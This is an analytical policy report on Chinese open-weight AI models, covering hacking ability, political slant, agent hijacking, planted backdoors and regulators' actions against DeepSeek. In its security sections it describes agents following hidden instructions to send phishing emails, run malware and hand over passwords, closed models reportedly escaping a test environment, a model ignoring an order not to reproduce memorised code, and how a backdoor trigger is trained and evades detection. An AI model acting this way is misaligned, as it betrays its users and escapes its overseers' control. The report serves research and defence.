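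On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview that spring. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

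Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers and governments that open ones are dangerous. Its finding about GLM-5.3's ability is still credible, because two governments found much the same. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and compared GLM-5.3 with models that it hosts and can add filters to.

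The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once each, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In those three, it moved between machines, built new connections inside the networks and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The company had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

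Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training, so the results probably overstate its ability to find unfamiliar flaws. Closed models do the same thing, so this is a weakness of such tests in general. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This may not matter to an attacker, but it should concern a company that wants to give GLM-5.3 access to its systems.

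### How far behind are open models?

In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that each open model most closely matched and counting the months between their releases.

The gap between open and closed models depended on the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a web application or taking software apart, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short exercises. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked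 hacking skill or because it was bad at long projects in general. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

Epoch AI, an American research group, produced a different estimate for a newer model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on the group's cyber index, at a level closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

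The two estimates overlap and do not show that the gap widened over the summer. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released up to February 2026, before AISI saw a large jump in ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. It said its result could not predict whether open models would match that jump. Epoch AI used a different index and measured GLM-5.3, which came out after the jump.

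The gap is also smaller on some tasks than others. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of exploit writing, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Z.ai's specialised security training may explain why GLM-5.3 caught up faster in exploit writing than in hacking as a whole.

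AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to fix software before an open model of similar strength appears. But a gap between release dates understates how much an open release changes for ordinary criminals. They could not simply sign up for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had restricted it to approved defenders. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of roughly that strength they could use.

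A cheaper model also lets an attacker try more targets. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable on that network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that both could solve reliably, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 $12.50.

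### The South Korean bank breaches

Attacks on South Korean financial companies in the autumn of 2026 are the most prominent case in which investigators have linked Chinese open-weight models to real harm. The breaches came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, at least seven companies had lost data on about 68,000 people, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and that AI now let people without specialist skills hack easily.

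The toll of the suspected AI-driven attacks soon rose to 16 companies and about 100,000 exposed personal records, South Korea's financial regulator said on 14 October (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Customers had already started to move their money, and demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion won (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*).

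*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports the findings of CrowdStrike, an American security company. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that automates penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). CrowdStrike also found traces of the language models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, the last of which is from the American company xAI. The attacker did some of the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run other companies' models. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Police did not yet know whether the attacker was one person or a group.

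The breaches are well established. Officials suspected that AI agents took part, and one private company identified a DeepSeek model among the attacker's tools. This evidence does not show how much the DeepSeek model contributed or whether the attacks would have failed without it, since the attacker also had American tools that might have been enough.

The open release would have removed a barrier only if the attacker used downloaded weights, because DeepSeek could have blocked requests made through its own service.

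The victims' weak defences were part of the problem. Regulators reviewed 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. A less capable model, or a patient human, might have got into some of these companies. AI may mainly have let the attacker work through many targets quickly.

An earlier campaign shows more clearly what a DeepSeek model can do for an attacker. Researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 2,431 files on an unprotected server in Hong Kong, including victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' notes in Chinese. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro revised exploits after failed attempts and built fake login pages to steal passwords. These attackers also combined a Chinese model with an American tool.

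Some misuse depends on having the weights. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute noted reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines. Someone else pays for the computing, and the model's developer can't cut the attackers off by closing an account.

### What defenders gain

The lack of refusals that worries CAISI also helps people who defend computer systems. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in, American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. The break-in appears to have been the work of closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, one of several such incidents that *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions.

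Investigators often have to show a model malicious code and ask how the code works. A filter on a hosted service may not distinguish their requests from an attacker's. Approval for a restricted model can also take days, which is too slow when an intruder is already inside the network.

Open weights also let defenders keep sensitive data in-house. Security teams work with source code, logs and reports of unfixed flaws that they often cannot send to another company. South Korean banks face a similar limit because rules require them to separate their networks. Lee reports that after the breaches, the authorities considered easing these rules so that banks could use more AI in their defences. A bank could run an open-weight model inside the separated network without waiting for the rules to change. However, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that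 a team running its own model must also provide its own access controls and monitoring.

The same models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. The roughly 2,400 flaws that Z.ai reported were spread across 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Defenders with restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found even more, with over 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders as a group therefore do not depend on open weights, although small companies and volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to join a restricted programme.

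Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Because fixes take time to write and install, attackers probably have the advantage in the first months after a model is released, especially against organisations that are slow to update. Over time, software that defenders have checked with the same models should have fewer flaws to exploit.

### Comparing American open-weight models

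To isolate the effect of foreign origin, testers would need to compare GLM-5.3 with an American open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. None of the tests above included one. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American closed models and other Chinese open ones, and Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own closed models. As late as October, Irregular and Epoch AI both ranked GLM-5.3 first among the open models they had tested.

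OpenAI's gpt-oss is the obvious American model to compare with GLM-5.3, but it is a year older and fell below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. It is safer to publish than GLM-5.3 because it is less capable, so comparing the two provides little evidence about whether American weights are harder to misuse than equally capable Chinese ones.

There are good reasons to expect a developer's country to make little difference to misuse. Open release removes the same protections whoever the developer is. The file that Z.ai published would help a criminal in Seoul or São Paulo just as much if an American company had published it. Developers in the same country also make different choices, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused biology questions more often than other Chinese models.

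A better comparison would run identical tests on open models from several countries, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi, has a suitable design. The institute gave the same 88 sets of safety questions to its own open models and to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and one AI model graded all the answers. It also compared the models, with GLM-5.2 added, on 311 tasks in which they act as agents in a browser or on a computer. Testers could add recent American open models to either set of tests and see whether any difference remained between similarly capable models.

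Foreign origin still matters indirectly. In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were publishing the open models most capable of hacking, while OpenAI and Anthropic required users to register for their strongest ones, so the extra help criminals received came from Chinese developers' decisions. But a government that replaced GLM-5.3 with an equally capable open model from a domestic company would create the same risk.

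Governments also have less power to act before a release when the developer is foreign. AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights four days later. The British and American governments could not have ordered the company to wait. They could pass laws requiring domestic developers to do so, but only the Chinese government could have required it of Moonshot.

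## Can a foreign model carry censorship, weak security or hidden behaviour?

A foreign model can carry all three, but the evidence for some is much stronger. Testers have repeatedly measured political slant in Chinese models, and at least some of it comes from the weights. Several Chinese models have also been poor at resisting hostile instructions, though American open-weight models did about as badly in the closest comparisons. In the laboratory, researchers can plant secret behaviour in a model, but nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate case in a released foreign model.

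### Political slant

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The amount of slant depends on the language of the question. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and measured the average share of party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so a buyer who tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the slant. These scores can't be compared with those from the DeepSeek evaluation because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. But it also put the new questions to R1-0528, which scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

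*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the newer experiments, measured how often models refused to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
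|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The Chinese models refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people for the government and 42% of requests that merely criticised it. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

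The gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models deflected more in Chinese, giving vague or heavily qualified answers instead of refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals will miss a lot of censorship in Chinese.

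The American models were also warier of requests about China. Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference between Chinese and American models in how much more they refused political requests than other harmful ones. An apparent 18-point difference disappeared when they left out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. Their strong result is the narrower one that Chinese models treat the same activity very differently when it takes place in China.

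#### Slant on a local machine

People who download a model escape any censorship filters on the developer's servers, but not censorship trained into the weights. If the training text includes a lot of state media, the model becomes more likely to repeat that media's claims. The developer may later train the model to refuse questions on sensitive subjects.

CrowdStrike found evidence of censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights. It ran the raw weights, without DeepSeek's app or API, and asked for computer code for various organisations. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. DeepSeek's filters can't have caused the refusals, because CrowdStrike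 wasn't using them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the slant reaches derivative models. A study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models built on them, and found traces of Chinese information controls in all ten. It also found that further training could reduce the restrictions but did not fully remove them. Sarah Cook describes the study for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

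The American company CTGT got a different result when it trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention China. According to DeepSeek's model, there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but according to CTGT's model, the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

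The difference could arise because a derivative made by further training starts from the Chinese weights, while a distilled model may not. But distillation does not always remove the slant. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama distilled from R1, and the distilled model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. The choice of training examples probably matters. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning and tested only one pair of models. A company that builds on a Chinese model should therefore test its own product.

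#### Estonia, Ukraine and American bias

Slant can also affect subjects that matter to other countries. In 2026, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* described a series of conversations with DeepSeek about Estonian security. DeepSeek was asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China. It described mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave recent examples of it. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official position, although the question had not mentioned China.

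These examples are credible but show little about how often such answers occur, because the service did not say how many questions it asked, how it chose them or which version of DeepSeek it used. The answers alone also can't establish the service's conclusion that Beijing aims to spread a distorted world view in the West. A company trying to satisfy Chinese regulators could produce the same slant without trying to influence Estonia.

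In an audit, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. According to CEPA, DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers repeated Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

There is less evidence about American slant. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek systems between July and September 2025. Chinese political subjects stood out among DeepSeek's refusals, while American politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, stood out among those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, so people who rarely ask about politics may never notice the pattern.

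Most of these studies tested for Chinese or Russian slant. CAISI, for example, scored agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points but not with the American government's. The existing evidence therefore shows that Chinese models are slanted on China, but not that American models are neutral on the United States. A government in Kenya or Brazil that wanted to compare Chinese and American models would need tests of both.

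### Weak security

An AI agent reads emails, documents and web pages while it works. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions in that material and hopes the agent will follow them. A model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in much the same form, so it has to learn which instructions to ignore.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

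A jailbreak helps a user who wants to misuse the model and usually harms someone else, while hijacking harms the user. Running the model locally does not prevent hijacking. If the law firm in Lyon let its own copy of a DeepSeek model send emails, an opponent could hide instructions in a letter to try to make the model send back confidential files.

#### GLM-5.2

By July 2026, at least one Chinese model was much better at resisting hijacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, with attacks planted in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and type of attack, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice scenarios and used the most effective one in the real test. None of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

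CAISI then used software that kept inventing new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist the public attacks, which might explain why it did better against those than against new ones. The second test was narrow, with only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had system-level safeguards, which may account for some of the remaining gap between them and GLM-5.2.

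#### Does nationality explain the weakness?

Two papers tested open-weight models from different countries by hiding malicious instructions in documents. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) used notices that warn pilots about hazards, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used documents that models relied on to produce compliance paperwork. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

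| Models | Aviation notices | Compliance paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| American, open weights | 57% to 64% (five models) | 86% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Chinese, open weights | 53% and 59% (two Qwen models) | 90% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| French, open weights | Not tested | 84% (Mistral 7B) |
| American, closed | Not tested | 56% (GPT-4o) and 11% (Claude Sonnet 5) |

In the aviation test, a Qwen model had the lowest rate and a Llama model the highest, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the compliance test, the three open models were within six points of each other, while the two American closed models were 45 points apart. The open models in that test were all small, so the test doesn't show that open release itself makes a model easier to hijack. Neither test suggests that Chinese open models are worse than American ones of similar size.

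Results from a public contest support this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names from the contestants. Contestants hijacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, more often than any other model, including the Chinese ones. They hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 least often, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that they hijacked every model at least once.

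The researchers later ran a selection of the successful attacks against all the models. These attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a hard science test but performed quite differently in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

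CAISI's 2025 warning about DeepSeek was still useful to anyone choosing a model at the time. But US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion, saying it "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The evaluation compared one Chinese company's models with those of two American companies, and most of the American models were closed, so it could not show that foreign origin caused the difference.

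### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger, without which the model behaves normally. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A researcher trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the researcher puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user. The resulting model corrects a user who writes that the capital of Peru is probably Quito, but agrees if the same message begins with "Quartz ledger:".

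Training spreads the association behind the backdoor across many of the model's weights, so there is no separate piece of code for an inspector to find and delete. In Khilar's experiments, the trigger worked nearly every time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

A trigger can also be a pattern in the user's behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. A more harmful model might write insecure code for a particular company or behave differently after a certain date.

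Weights are only numbers, so a backdoor in them can't send data anywhere unless the software running the model provides a way to do so. A backdoored model that can only summarise letters could return a false summary, while a backdoored agent that can browse the web and send emails could leak the letters.

These experiments prove that backdoors are possible in both Chinese and American models, but not that any company has released one on purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case in 2025, and in July 2026 Albergotti wrote that no solid evidence had ever confirmed officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

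#### Did DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a suspicious case. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry, location or the group that ran it. It tested 121 combinations of details and repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

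Each combination produced 250 answers, so about 68 were vulnerable for Tibet, compared with about 48 in the baseline. If the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase that large in one or two of the 120 comparisons. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Another AI model graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time in a sample of 85 that a person had checked.

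In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but R1 left out the login checks, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 may have learned to associate certain groups with something bad while DeepSeek was training it to follow Chinese political rules. That association could then have affected its work on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Unusual or distressing details may also distract a model. Results from the prompts about customers run by the Islamic State would help to test this idea, but CrowdStrike did not publish a full breakdown.

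This would also make a strange backdoor, because a saboteur would want something more reliable and harder to notice. The trigger words are obvious, most of the code is still secure when they appear, and 19% is insecure even without them. But a Uyghur organisation that used R1 to build its website would be at risk whatever the cause, and should have someone check the code.

#### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

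Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million prompts, and a tester tries 10,000 random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The tester will miss the backdoor about 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the tester would need about three million prompts, and would still have to recognise the answer as suspicious. Yet a service that handled ten million prompts a day would trigger it about ten times a day.

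A secret phrase could be far rarer. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model that Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows almost six billion billion four-token sequences. A tester who tried sequences at random would have practically no chance of finding the right one.

More sophisticated methods do better, but none is reliable. Khilar describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 planted backdoors with no false alarms. Khilar's own method, which examines the weights without running the model, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed completely when the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to evade it. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding poisoned models, three automated search methods found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

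Khilar's method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison. A firm in Texas could use it to check whether a contractor had tampered with a copy of Qwen, but not whether Alibaba had planted something in the original. Cryptographers have also proved, under certain mathematical assumptions, that someone who designs the weights of some simpler neural networks can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find.

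An article in Just Security proposes standards that every model, American or foreign, would have to pass. It describes jailbreaking, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment as "all measurable". That is reasonable for jailbreaking and hijacking, where testers can count how often known attacks work. It is too optimistic for backdoors, because a test that finds none does not show that none exist. The article also says that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but GLM-5.2's record against public hijacking attacks makes that doubtful for at least the hijacking part of the test.

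American models carry the same risk. A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor in one, and so could an outsider who slipped poisoned text into the training data. Closed models are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can scan GLM-5.2's file, but customers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude have to rely on the developer to check the model.

Foreign origin may still affect how likely a backdoor is, because a hostile government could pressure a company it controls to add one. Buyers have to judge that risk from what they know of the company and its government, since tests of the model can't settle it. They can limit the damage from any model by reviewing the code it writes and giving agents access only to the files and tools they need.

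## What protection do users of a chatbot run from abroad have?

EU law gives people in the European Union the same privacy rights against a foreign chatbot as against a European one, and South Korea's privacy regulator also applies Korean law to services run from abroad. But these laws are hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or money in the country, as regulators found when DeepSeek's app spread around the world in January 2025.

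Suppose a woman in Turin uploads a blood test to a chatbot run from China and asks whether she needs a doctor. The company stores the file in China, where the authorities may be able to obtain it under laws she has no practical way to challenge. The chatbot may misread the result, and its only warning about false answers may be in English. If her twelve-year-old son opens an account, the company may not check his age. The company may also have no office in Italy to take her complaint. If she sues in Italy and wins, she may have to ask a Chinese court to make the company pay.

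An American chatbot with no European office would leave her with most of the same problems.

### How EU law reaches a company with no European office

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company with an establishment in the EU. Article 3(2) extends it to companies without one if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or monitor their behaviour there. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) applied this "targeting criterion" to DeepSeek in a January report. Regulators look for signs that a company wants European users, because a website that can be opened in Europe does not meet the test on that basis alone. Berlin's privacy commissioner, for example, pointed out that DeepSeek's app worked in German and had a German description in the app stores.

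A company that meets the test must explain what it does with personal data, have a legal ground for each use, keep the data secure and let people exercise their rights. Usually it must also appoint a representative in the EU whom users and regulators can contact. A privacy authority can order it to stop processing data, or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the representative does not have to hold any of the company's money.

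A company without a main office in the EU may also have to answer to the privacy authorities of every EU country, while a company with one deals mostly with the authority of the country where that office is, often Ireland. After Italy acted against DeepSeek, regulators in twelve other EU countries opened investigations, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a survey of regulators' responses. The board that coordinates the EU's privacy authorities widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general.

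### Italy's order to stop using Italians' data

On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The authority rejected this two days after its request. In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), it found that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy. The website was still open and existing users could log in, although new registrations were limited. The authority also found that the companies had failed to answer its main questions, had no EU representative, and published a privacy policy only in English that did not give the legal ground for each use of data. It treated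 storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules.

The authority issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows it to limit or ban data processing. The order required the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or risk fines and criminal penalties. The authority also opened a fuller investigation.

Garante privacy said in a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it had blocked DeepSeek. But it addressed the order to the companies behind DeepSeek and did not require internet providers to block the website. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app.

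DeepSeek's website seems to have stayed open to users in Italy. In a decision that December, Italy's competition authority said the web chat had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. Six days before the decision, the authority's officials had asked the chatbot several questions in Italian and recorded its reply.

### Italian warnings about false answers

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It opened a case against DeepSeek under Articles 20 to 22 of the Consumer Code, which prohibit unfair and misleading commercial practices. AGCM objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented answers that chatbots sometimes give. DeepSeek's existing warning said that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

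AGCM took months to reach DeepSeek. It tried to send its notice on 2 April 2025 and got no response, so it published the notice in its official bulletin on 16 June, according to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company's written offer of commitments to the authority. DeepSeek asked to see the file in late August and attended a hearing in September, represented by lawyers in Milan.

DeepSeek argued that no AI company could eliminate hallucinations and that its warnings were already sufficient, but it offered changes anyway. AGCM (2025) accepted them on 16 December and made them binding:

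- A permanent notice in Italian under the chat box tells users to check answers because they may be inaccurate, and a similar notice appears on the sign-up page.
- A further warning appears with answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
- People who connect from Italy see the full terms of use in Italian.
- DeepSeek will try to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further and improving its use of online sources.

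DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes. If it did not comply, AGCM could fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of up to 30 days. AGCM closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

The woman in Turin would now get a warning she could read next to the answer about her blood test. Her file would still go to China, because the commitments did not cover where DeepSeek stores data. One of the two Italian authorities had also approved the wording for DeepSeek's Italian sign-up page, even though the other had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

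A third authority, the communications regulator AGCom, thought the case belonged to it. It argued that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and came under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. AGCM replied that a chatbot making small talk or writing a poem is not searching the web, and that consumer law still applies under the DSA. The disagreement matters beyond Italy because the DSA gives users little protection from a chatbot it doesn't cover.

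AGCM reached similar settlements with France's Mistral and with the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. By April 2026, permanent Italian warnings had appeared below the chat windows, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). AGCM found no infringement in any of the three cases, so it treated the Chinese company much as it treated the French one.

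### South Korea's negotiated return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened a similar inquiry in late January 2025 under the country's Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not properly considered Korean privacy rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the commission recommended suspending the service while DeepSeek made improvements, and that DeepSeek agreed. The app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February.

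The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to The Korea Times (2025). The commission advised these users not to enter personal information.

The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with information about their devices, networks and apps, to a Chinese company called Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, according to GDN Online. Users also had no way to keep their prompts out of DeepSeek's training data until the company added an opt-out on 17 March, according to *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

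DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, but it had no age check at registration. It added one during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The commission recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would have the same legal effect as an official order.

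The app returned on 28 April with a Korean-language privacy policy. DeepSeek had accepted only some of the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission was evidently pleased with the result, because that November it discussed the case in the final round of a government competition for proactive administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

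Korean users gained more from the privacy order than Italian users did. They got an age check, an opt-out, a privacy policy in Korean and an end to one undisclosed data flow. But the commission did not make DeepSeek keep their data outside China, so the risk that the Chinese authorities would access it remained.

### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

Berlin's privacy commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1) of the GDPR by sending users' personal data to China for storage (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). A company may send personal data out of the EU if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, or if the company adds safeguards that keep protection at the European level. The Commission has made no such decision for China. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown equivalent protection, because the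 Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies and DeepSeek's users have no effective legal remedies in China.

On 6 May 2025, Kamp asked DeepSeek to either remove its app from German app stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. It refused. She could have fined the company but chose not to because she could not have collected the fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

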